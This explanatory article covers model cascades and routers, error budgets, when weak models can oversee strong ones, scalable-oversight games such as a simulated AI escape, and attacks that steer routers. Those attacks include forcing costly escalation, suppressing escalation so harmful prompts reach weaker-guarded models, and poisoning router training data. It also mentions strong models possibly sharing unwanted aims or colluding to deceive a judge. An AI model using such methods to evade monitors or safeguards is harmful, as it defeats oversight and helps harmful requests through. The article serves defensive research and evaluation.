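A cascade in the usual order can have the same problem, because an expensive model isn't better at everything. On texts written from structured data, the decision model pplx had a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 79% for gpt-6-sol, which cost more than 100 times as much. Sending those texts to gpt-6-sol could make the verdicts worse. A builder can check for this by plotting accuracy against the escalation rate separately for each kind of case, since overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one kind falls.

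### Setting the threshold from an error budget

The shop can't tell from any of these scores how many wrong answers to expect at a given threshold. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) starts from the error rate instead. It works for questions with a limited list of possible answers, such as multiple choice, and proceeds as follows.

1. The builder chooses an error rate α for each model, say 10%, and collects labelled calibration questions, say 199 of them.
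2. The small model answers each question 16 times. An answer's score is the share of the 16 runs that did not produce it, so an answer that came up 10 times scores 6/16, or 0.375.
3. The builder sorts the scores of the 199 correct answers from lowest to highest and takes the 180th as the cut-off. About 90% of the correct answers score at or below it.
4. For a new question, the small model again answers 16 times. Every option that scores at or below the cut-off goes into the *prediction set*.
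5. If the set contains exactly one answer, the cascade returns it. If it contains several or none, the question goes to the large model, which has its own cut-off. If the large model doesn't narrow the set to one either, the cascade returns that model's most frequent answer.

Suppose the 16 runs give option A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a cut-off of 0.50, only A remains and the cascade accepts it. With a cut-off of 0.80, A and B remain, so the question goes to the large model. A smaller α raises the cut-off, which usually enlarges the sets and sends more questions to the large model.

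Each model's prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee for the whole cascade is weaker, because the cascade returns an answer only when a set has shrunk to a single answer, and those sets may be wrong more often. With K models, the chance that the cascade accepts a single answer and that answer is wrong is at most Kα. To keep that chance to at most 10% with two models, a builder must set α to 5%.

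This limit is a share of all questions, including those on which no set shrank to one answer. If the cascade accepts a single answer on only 20% of questions, a limit of 10% allows half of those accepted answers to be wrong. Answers that the last model returns by default, without a single-answer set, have no guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over easy and hard questions. If 85% of questions are easy, the sets could contain the right answer for 99% of the easy questions and only 40% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall.

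All of this assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions closely enough to be *exchangeable*, meaning the two groups could be shuffled together without changing the odds. Dou and colleagues met this condition by splitting each benchmark at random, but a live service can't do that with questions it hasn't received yet. In their tests of a pair of Llama models with α at 10%, the sets omitted the correct answer 13.0% of the time on medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and 12.4% on school science questions (ARC-Challenge). Both figures exceed 10% but stay within the two-model limit of 20%. On the other six benchmarks, the rate was no more than about 10%.

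The method can't detect a particular confident mistake. If all 16 runs give the same wrong answer, that answer gets the best possible score, and the cascade will accept it unless the cut-off is very loose. Calibration only limits how often this happens. If none of the small model's runs gives the correct answer on more than about 10% of the calibration questions, the correct answers to those questions all score 1 and push the cut-off to 1. Every option then enters every set, and the cascade escalates every question. This happened with the Llama pair on two hard benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, while on an easy reading test the cascade kept the small model's answer for 95.6% of questions.

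Escalating every question is safe but expensive, since the operator pays for both models. At the study's price ratio of 2.7, the cascade saves money only if the small model answers more than 37% of questions without escalating. Dou and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than the best confidence or agreement threshold in 49 of 72 comparisons and less accurate in 17, though they chose the settings for both methods using the test questions. The method's main advantage is therefore its stated error limit. A service with open-ended answers can't use the method until it has a way to group equivalent answers.

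### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

An agent working through a long task can go wrong at any step, before there is a finished answer to score. With Anthropic's advisor tool, the smaller model chooses only when to call the advisor. The call contains no question. The server forwards the whole transcript so far, and the advisor typically replies with 400 to 700 tokens of text.

In its launch tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. Some of the saving may come from other differences between the two setups. According to the footnotes, Sonnet alone ran with adaptive thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking turned off and a system prompt written for the tool.

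The test with the smaller Haiku 4.5 is easier to interpret because every run had thinking turned off and Haiku did not use the special prompt. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less. Newer models have since replaced all three, so a builder would need to repeat the comparison with current ones.

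Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when such an agent should hand over its task completely. The system keeps a running estimate B of the chance that the weak model's finished answer will be right, and updates it after each token from signals such as token probabilities. Let q be the strong model's chance of success, γ the price of handing over, L the loss from a wrong answer, and κ the price of each further step by the weak model. With T steps in total, the simple form of the rule is to escalate at step t if

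B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step, this rule is the same as the previous one, with B, q and γ/L in place of p₁, p₂ and c. The threshold is higher earlier in the task because escalating also saves the cost of the remaining steps. With the values in Shaikh's simulation, the threshold falls from 0.83 at the first step to 0.75 at the last.

The simple form ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. In a simulation where the weak model started with a 60% chance of success, the simple form escalated 62% of queries at the first token and reached 93.4% accuracy. A schedule that accounts for later evidence escalated only 40% of queries overall and reached 96.0% accuracy.

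Shaikh then tested a fixed threshold on 257 short Python tasks, using a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters that could hand over to one with 7 billion. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks. Escalating whenever B fell below 0.5 raised this to 74.7%, and handovers came on average 29% of the way through the answer. The system generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned failing answers early. Deciding only after the answer was finished gave about the same accuracy as escalating early, but used 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These counts weight tokens from both models equally, although a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation, so the real saving is probably smaller.

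The estimate B can't detect a failure that produces the same signals as a success. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures like this, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, just when the system needed more help, so an operator who watched only the bill would see an improvement. In the Qwen test, the uncertainty in each token also stopped distinguishing failures from successes for part of the answer, and was briefly higher for successes than for failures.

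An agent won't ask for help if it doesn't notice that it is lost. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a shop's refund calculation and misunderstands the rule on vouchers. It writes the fix and a test based on the same misunderstanding, and the test passes. No error message appears, each step follows logically from the last, and the agent's token probabilities stay high. Every signal it could use to judge whether it needs help depends on its misreading of the rule. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Claude is most likely to ask before it settles on a plan, when it keeps hitting the same error, and before it reports that the task is finished. Repeated errors can prompt a request only if the mistake causes them, and the voucher mistake doesn't.

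Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation reports that, without extra instructions, the smaller model tends to call the advisor too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. A short reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, made no measurable difference for Sonnet, and slightly lowered the pass rate for Opus. When an agent would normally have first called the advisor at the seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little information.

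A firmer remedy is to stop relying on the agent to judge difficulty. One of Anthropic's suggested prompts requires the agent to call the advisor before it first writes a file or changes anything, even for a one-line edit. The refund agent would have to consult the advisor before writing its fix, however confident it was. A close variant of this prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark by about 4 points. A similar rule raised Opus's scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been consulting the advisor too rarely, but it also caused needless calls on other tasks, and the net effect on a mixed workload was roughly zero.

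The rule is still only an instruction, and the model may not follow it. Developers can use an API setting to force a call with some models, but several of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject that setting. With those models, developers who need a guaranteed check have to build it into the surrounding software, for example by having the program run a separate review before it accepts the agent's first change.

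## Finding out what the weak model cannot judge

A separate review of the refund agent's first change helps only if the reviewer notices that the agent misread the rule on vouchers. Weak models can fail as judges in three ways. A weak model may not detect that its own answer is wrong. It may flag its answer as uncertain but be unable to predict whether the strong model would do better. Or it may be unable to follow the strong model's work well enough to review it. A model may have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

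### Recognising its own mistakes

Suppose the shop refunds only what a customer paid in money, but its small model doesn't have this rule. A customer returns a $30 lamp bought with $25 and a $5 voucher, and the model writes a reply promising a $30 refund. If the shop asks the model to check its reply, the model calculates the refund without the rule and gets $30 again.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem between related models. In the study, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult exam questions in their own words, and nine models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave an objective measure of their accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the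 same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The two models' multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51% respectively. The two formats aren't equally hard, so the 30-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B is only approximate, but the judge also rated the less accurate model higher. If a judge with ten times as many parameters accepts so many of a related model's mistakes, a small model checking its own work will probably accept many too.

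To test for this, a builder can collect wrong answers that the weak model gave with high confidence. There may be many, as there were in the hallucination tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues. The builder pairs each wrong answer with a right answer to the same question and asks the model, in a new conversation, which is right. Both answers should have the same length and style, or the model may choose the one that reads like its own writing. If the model does no better than the 50% expected from guessing, moving the threshold won't help, because the model can't distinguish these mistakes from correct answers.

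The builder should then repeat the test with the relevant information in the prompt. If the small model picks the right refund once it has the voucher rule, the shop can fix the problem by always supplying the rule. If it still picks the wrong refund, the shop needs a different checker.

### Predicting whether the strong model would do better

A router has to estimate how much the strong model would improve on the weak one's answer. It can instead learn only which topics usually need the strong model. It will then send "What is 17 + 25?" to the strong model because the question is about maths, even though the weak model would also answer 42.

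In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested how far routers rely on this shortcut. Their benchmark, DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized"), covers coding, maths, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, prompts with private information and harmful requests, with separate results for each category. Many of the questions are deliberately simple, by which they mean that the weak model answers them as well as the strong one. These include 50 sums with a single operation, 50 beginner programming tasks and 540 easy problems from the coding site LeetCode. A router that judged difficulty well would send almost all of these to the weak model.

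Three of the five routers tested came from RouteLLM, an open-source project that trained them on 80,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena and 120,000 synthetic examples. These routers chose between GPT-4o and a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The other two were commercial products from Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows the share of each category that the routers sent to the strong model. MT-Bench is a standard set of 160 questions in eight categories.

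| Router | One-step sums | Beginner code | Easy LeetCode | MT-Bench coding | MT-Bench writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 45% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama-based classifier | 100% | 92% | 100% | 80% | 55% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 70% | 32% | 24% | 50% | 75% | 69% |
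| Bedrock, Claude models | 64% | 30% | 7% | 50% | 70% | 10% |

The open-source routers sent nearly all the sums and beginner programming tasks to GPT-4o. They sent it a smaller share of the MT-Bench coding questions, which are meant to be harder, so difficulty can't explain their choices. Adding maths or coding words to prompts about other subjects, such as writing and role-play, changed the routing decision 98% of the time on average.

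Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of MT-Bench maths questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%, and also moved questions in other categories, such as role-play, to the weak model. The router's scores for maths questions were so close together that no threshold in that range could pick out the hard ones without also moving much of the other traffic.

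Kassem and colleagues conclude that the commercial routers have the same limitations, but the table supports a milder conclusion. Both sent the strong model a smaller share of the easy coding tasks than of the MT-Bench tasks, as a router that responds to difficulty would. They did worse on sums, sending about two thirds to the strong model. The sums are also the clearest evidence against the open-source routers, because some of the easy LeetCode problems might be too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model.

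Routing by topic is reasonable if one model is better at nearly everything in a topic. An August 2026 paper cited in *False Floors* (2026) is titled *Most of the LLM routing gap is task type*. If that is true of a service's own traffic, a simple list assigning each topic to a model could replace most of what a trained router does.

The routing of harmful requests is more worrying. The matrix-factorization router sent 48 of 50 to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which complied with every one. GPT-4o refused all 50 when they were in plain language, so adding the router to save money would have let through 48 requests that GPT-4o alone would have blocked. However, GPT-4o complied with 60% of the requests when the researchers reworded them with persuasive arguments.

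The training data may explain this. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 requests closely resembled examples the router had learned from. A router trained on people's preferences learns which answers people liked, and someone who asks for help with a crime may prefer the model that gives it. Anthropic also sends some dangerous requests to a weaker model, but deliberately. Sending these requests to a weaker model is safe only if that model refuses them or can't help with them, so a team with a cost router has to test how its cheapest model handles them.

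A builder can test whether a router does more than recognize topics by running both models on a labelled sample and comparing results within each topic. Suppose the sample contains 200 coding requests, and on 40 of them the strong model is right where the weak one is wrong. If the router sends 100 of the 200 to the strong model, a random choice of 100 would include about 20 of those 40. A router that sends 22 of them is doing little better than chance. If it sends 35, it is finding most of the requests where the strong model helps.

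A builder can try this test without running any models by using a public collection of model answers. Moslem and Kelleher describe one, RouterBench, with more than 405,000 stored answers from 11 models on seven tasks. But such collections consist mostly of standard benchmarks, which Kassem and colleagues criticise for having too few easy questions, so a builder should add some trivial ones in every topic. The builder should also repeat the test when the traffic changes, because evaluations of safety routing "break under distribution shift", according to the subtitle of *False Floors*.

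### Following the strong model's work

Suppose a strong coding agent changes two files in the shop's refund system. One change adds the voucher's value to the refund, and the other does the same thing at a later step. Each looks correct on its own, but together they pay out the voucher twice. A weak reviewer that can't trace the calculation across both files approves the work. (Whether the shop's owner agreed to the change is a separate question, and a reviewer can get that wrong even if it understands the code.)

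Early research showed that a weak supervisor can be useful. Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong model could become more accurate than its teacher, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge debates between stronger ones. A builder also needs to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows.

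Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker. They paired models in both roles and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

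With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. When two models are 400 points apart, voters prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds at that gap.

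| Game | The overseer's task | How ratings change with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseers improve faster than attackers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Attackers improve faster than overseers | 10.0% |
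| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, attackers stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. It is much higher than the rates for the other games, but a player acting at random almost never wins those. By these estimates, an overseer 400 points behind would fail to find hidden faults in code about nine times in ten, and would fail more often against stronger attackers.

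Even these low figures depend on the overseer being able to use intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an attacker of equal general ability, and loses one point of that advantage for each point by which the attacker's general ability exceeds its own. With a gap of 400, it has no advantage left and succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 gives it a 76% chance at each step and a 58% chance of passing both. Three steps would give 82% at each but only 56% overall, because there are more chances to fail. The figures above use the number of steps with the highest overall chance. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the steps are independent, but a mistake at one step could easily cause another at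 the next.

The 10% figure for Backdoor Code also calls for caution. The attacker added a fault to a Python program, which still had to pass its normal tests but give a wrong result on an input the attacker chose. The overseer then read the code without its comments. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% is an extrapolation from the fitted lines rather than an observed result. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, not because their working faults were harder to find. The programs were also much simpler than real software, where a fault can involve several files.

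The games still show that whether a weak overseer is good enough depends on the task as well as the size of the capability gap. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rising with ability, then flat again once a model has mastered the task. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game where the best strategy is known. Two models far apart in general ability can both be good enough to check whether a refund matches a receipt. On a harder task, a much smaller gap can leave the weaker model below the minimum for that task.

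The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may also be harder to follow because their written reasoning reveals less. Reviewers often rely on this reasoning to understand what the strong model is doing. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A reviewer who learns less from the reasoning has to infer more from the actions, which is likely to be harder for a weak model.

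A builder can test whether a reviewer can follow the strong model's work by planting faults in known locations, as in Backdoor Code. The last part of this section describes how.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

A reviewer as capable as the agent may still miss the agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. Comparing the two models' accuracy can't reveal this, because two models that are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same questions or on completely different ones.

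Goel and colleagues developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. If they err independently, both are right on 64% of questions. Both are wrong on 4%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually give the same answer to 90 questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.71. A CAPA of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

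CAPA extends an older measure called error consistency, which counts only whether each model was right or wrong. Error consistency therefore treats two models with different wrong answers the same as two with identical wrong answers. The difference matters in a cascade because software can detect when two models disagree. If the correct refund is $25 but the agent calculates $30 and the reviewer calculates $20, the software can detect the disagreement and ask a person. It can't do this if both calculate $30.

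The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. For every question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. If one model assigns 49% to the first of two options and the other assigns it 51%, they count as agreeing about half the time, even though their top answers differ.

In the marking experiment, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the difference in scores was deserved, since more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, and the builder has to measure how similar the two models are.

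Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. These results cover only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so a team using two current models to review code still has to count the faults that both miss.

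A weak model can add knowledge that a stronger one lacks if the two make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues repeated Burns and colleagues' experiment, in which strong models are trained on a weak model's labels, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, and the training raised this by 7.4 points. The gains were larger when the two models' errors were less alike. On some questions, the weak model was right but the strong model was still wrong after training on correct labels. Strong models trained on the weak model's labels instead answered 42% of these questions correctly.

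### Should the overseer be weak or strong?

Cost is the most obvious argument for a weak overseer. An operator that can afford to run a small model on every action may be able to run a large one on only a few. Developers may also understand an older, smaller model better because they have had more time to test it.

If a strong model has learned to pursue aims its developers don't want, a copy of it may share those aims and approve actions it should report. A weaker model is less likely to be able to plan and hide such behaviour, so developers can be more confident that it is not working against them. Debate has a similar weakness to using a copy. Engels and colleagues point out that it relies on the two debaters opposing each other, and that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

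The argument for a strong overseer is that it understands more. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers became better as their general ability increased. Goel and colleagues found that stronger judges' scores also rose more with the accuracy of the model being marked. For a given level of similarity between judge and model, the increase was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.86 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 1.04 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Similarity had its greatest effect on judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so a small judge can be more biased towards models like itself, even if it was chosen for its independence.

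Greater general ability helps overseers more on some tasks than on others. In the game Backdoor Code, overseers improved only slightly as their general ability rose. For code review like this, a team might gain more by running extra tests on the code than by paying for a larger reviewer. The team would have to check this on its own software, because the faults in the game were relatively simple.

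OpenAI's published systems use checkers of very different sizes. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, to review the company's coding agents after each session. It examined the agents' reasoning and tool use, and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four successive layers of monitoring before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation.

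A probe on the strong model has features of both weak and strong overseers. It is small, but it can use information that the strong model has already computed and that a separate small model might never infer from the text. It still detects only patterns like those in its training examples.

Most teams can reasonably have the weak model review everything, provided they have measured which faults it can find. They can then use a stronger reviewer, preferably one that makes different errors, for the kinds of work where the weak model fails. The weak model shouldn't be the only one to decide which work needs the stronger reviewer, because it may confidently approve work with faults it can't detect.

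### Finding the point where the judge is guessing

A team can measure the gap by planting faults that are increasingly hard to spot in work known to be sound, and finding the level at which the weak judge does no better than chance. For the shop's coding agent, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Collect code changes that the strong agent wrote and that experienced programmers have confirmed are correct.
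2. Make a copy of each change and plant one fault in it. As in Backdoor Code, the faulty version should pass the normal tests and fail on a specific input, which proves that the fault is real.
3. Sort the faults into levels by how hard they are to find, for example by how long skilled programmers take to find them. The weak judge's own results can't be used for this, because the levels would then show only what the judge had already missed.
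4. Show the judge the sound and faulty versions of each change in random order, and ask which one has the fault. Guessing gets 50% right.
5. Repeat the test with a stronger judge and compare the results at each level.

The following table shows invented results for 100 pairs at each level.

| Level | Planted fault | Weak judge correct | Strong judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every refund is zero | 98 | 100 |
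| 2 | The refund ignores vouchers | 89 | 98 |
| 3 | Rounding goes wrong on orders of three or more items | 72 | 94 |
| 4 | Two files each add the voucher to the refund | 54 | 87 |
| 5 | The refund is paid twice if two requests arrive together | 49 | 63 |

A judge that guesses on 100 pairs will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so the weak judge's results at levels 4 and 5 are no evidence of ability. With only 25 pairs per level, even 17 correct answers, or 68%, could easily be luck. A team with a limited number of faults should therefore test fewer levels with more pairs in each.

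At level 4, the strong judge finds most of the faults that the weak one can't. The shop could send every change that touches more than one file to the strong judge, however confident the weak one is. The software can count the files, so this rule doesn't depend on the weak model detecting which changes it can't judge. At level 5, even the strong judge gets more than a third of the pairs wrong, so the shop would do better to add a test that sends two requests at once or to have a programmer review the change.

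The judge's real job is to review one version without knowing whether it has a fault, which is harder than choosing between two versions. The team should also test it on single changes, using the prompt and threshold it will have in operation. If the judge flags sound changes as often as faulty ones, its verdicts give no information about which changes are faulty, even if its miss rate is low. For example, a judge that flags 90% of both has a miss rate of only 10%.

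Planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones, because an edit may leave an odd variable name or a change in style. The team can include some real faults from past incidents to check whether the judge is relying on such traces. The team should repeat the test with new faults when it replaces the strong agent, because the new agent may write code that the judge can't follow.

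## Testing whether users can steer the choice of model

Tests with planted faults show what a judge misses when nobody is trying to mislead it, but some users will try. In several experiments, researchers added a short piece of text to requests without changing the question, and nearly every request went to the model they had chosen.

### What attackers want and what they can see

Whether an attacker tries to force or suppress escalation depends on the goal.

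| Goal | Effect on escalation | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Run up the operator's bill | Forced | The operator, and other users if the service slows down |
| Get the strong model at the weak model's price | Forced | The operator |
| Give other people worse answers | Suppressed | Those people |
| Reach the least guarded model | Suppressed, if the weak model refuses less | Anyone the answer helps to harm |

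Suppose a service charges 2 cents a question, and pays 5 cents for each answer from the strong model and 0.1 cents for each from the weak one. If the router escalates 30% of questions, the average cost is about 1.6 cents and the service makes a small profit. A customer who alters every question so that the router escalates it costs the service 5 cents each time and pays 3 cents less than the strong model's price. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call this arbitrage. It works only if the strong model can still answer the altered questions well, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run up the service's bill.

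An attacker can worsen other people's answers only by altering their requests in transit or corrupting the router's training data. Anyone who can intercept requests can also read and rewrite them, so rerouting may then be the smaller problem.

Attackers also differ in how much they can see. Those with full access have the router's code and parameters, as anyone does when the router is open source. Others can only submit text and read the score it gets. An attacker with no access to the router sees only the answers, perhaps with their price or response time, but can practise on a similar router and hope the results carry over. An operator can hide the router's scores but can't stop attackers from practising this way. The same distinctions apply to misuse classifiers and to agents that read planted instructions, but they need separate tests.

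### Forcing requests up to the strong model

Shafran and colleagues tested the three RouteLLM routers described earlier and a fourth from the same project, which compares each question with past ones. They set each router to send about half of ordinary questions to the strong model, then added the same short string to every question. When they had full access to the router, the string moved 73–100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak model to the strong one, depending on the router and the benchmark. It never moved a question from the strong model to the weak one. On school maths problems with GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, so a customer could have used the string to get better answers.

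The researchers then tried each string on routers it had not been developed for. On multiple-choice exam questions, the strings redirected to the strong model between 16% and 82% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. Telling the router to treat a question as complex did not work well, so a filter that looks for such instructions would miss the attacks that succeed.

In late 2024 they also tried the strings on three commercial routers, using 72 questions. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's questions to the stronger model and multiplied the bill by 1.7. NotDiamond already sent 82% of questions to the stronger model, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the rest. The strings also moved a few questions from the stronger model to the weaker one, so the stronger model's share rose by about 3 percentage points at most. On OpenRouter, 9 of the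 40 strings moved every question to GPT-4o, which raised the bill more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect.

In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) significantly raised the share of questions reaching expensive models on several open-source and commercial systems. Their attack needed only a stand-in for the hidden router. They argue that earlier attacks fail against hidden routers because those attacks need inside access or depend on hand-written prompts, but the Unify result suggests that this claim is too strong.

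A cascade that judges a finished draft can be just as easy to steer. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested cascades that answer questions about pictures and escalate when the small model's confidence is low. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the chosen answer, the average probability across the whole response, and the agreement between five repeated responses. The attack altered the picture but not the question. It relied on access to the small model's internals, but not on knowing which confidence measure or threshold the gate used.

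Thresholds that normally escalated as few as 10% of questions then escalated nearly all of them. For the small model Gemma 4 E2B, on a set of university-level questions, the mean probability of the chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and the agreement score from 0.55 to 0.30. All three measures fell, so switching from one to another would not have helped. The answers improved because the large model was giving them. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 74% to 90%, so an operator that tracked only quality would have seen the change as an improvement.

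### Holding requests down at the weak model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on the same four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table gives the share of targeted school maths problems that the attack moved to the other model.

| Router | Forced, scores only | Forced, no access | Suppressed, scores only | Suppressed, no access |
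|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Matrix factorization | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| Comparison with past questions | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Llama-based classifier | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

Suppressing escalations was harder on average than forcing them, but attackers could do both with the matrix-factorization router. When the attacker could see that router's scores, the system's result on the maths problems fell from 38% to 15%, about what Mixtral gets alone. With the Llama-based router, the attacker with less information suppressed more escalations, so a team that tests only the best-informed attacker can miss the worst result. The no-access figures are probably too high because the researchers used the four tested routers to prepare that attack.

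Suppression can also get around safeguards. Zhang and colleagues sent the system 250 harmful prompts. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to about 10% of them, and Mixtral alone to 76%. With the matrix-factorization router set to send half of the prompts to each model, the combined rate was 43% before any attack on the routing and 73% under attack. As in the tests by Kassem and colleagues, much of the damage came from the router itself, and a team should fix that before working on defenses against users who manipulate the routing.

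At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the security company Adversa AI that a short phrase before a harmful request led GPT-5's router to choose a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

An attacker can also interfere before the router is in use. Some routers learn from public websites where people vote for the better of two answers, and attackers can vote dishonestly. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, found that poisoned ratings could make a router pick the attacker's chosen model up to 97.93% of the time when a request contained a particular pattern. Their attacks on routers already in use succeeded up to 72.77% of the time. A poisoned router works normally on other requests, so a test on ordinary traffic won't reveal the poisoning.

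Lin and colleagues found that routers which compare new questions with past ones, without training a model, were the most robust. But Shafran and colleagues got a router of this kind to send the strong model at least 90% of the questions it would otherwise have sent to the weak one, and the table above shows similar figures for forced escalation.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that when a router learns from its own traffic, an attacker who can send many requests and influence where they go may bias the next round of training. Training can also become biased without an attacker. If the router keeps sending one kind of question to a model that handles it badly, it collects few examples of another model handling it well.

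### Attacking the small model and the gate together

An attack on only one part of a cascade may achieve little. If it makes the small model answer wrongly, the gate may detect the error and call the large model, which corrects it. If it affects only the gate, the small model may still answer correctly. Sun and colleagues therefore attacked the small model and the gate at once. They tested 33 cascade configurations built from 12 language models on nine datasets. Every configuration used a small language model as the gate.

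The largest effects were an 84.6% fall in accuracy, a 148.9% rise in token cost and a 108.9% rise in running time. These are relative changes, so a drop in accuracy from 78% to 12% would be an 84.6% fall. The largest fall in accuracy and the largest rise in cost came from opposite settings of the attack, and no cascade had both at once.

On a dataset of news headlines, one cascade was right 78% of the time. An attack designed only to cause wrong answers cut accuracy to 23% and token cost by 46%, because the gate kept accepting the small model's mistakes. An attack designed to raise cost increased it by 67%, but accuracy fell only to 63%. An attack that combined the two goals cut accuracy to 43.5% and raised cost by 19%. Even random text noticeably lowered accuracy and raised costs across the datasets.

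The attack also carried over to cascades built from commercial models that the researchers could reach only through an API. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points, for example from 94% to 74.5%. The bill also fell in these tests, by 15% to 45%, although the study describes the attack as raising costs here too. These tests are therefore evidence that the attack can suppress escalation, and the study's other results are more relevant to a team worried about its bill.

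### Why the gate gives way first

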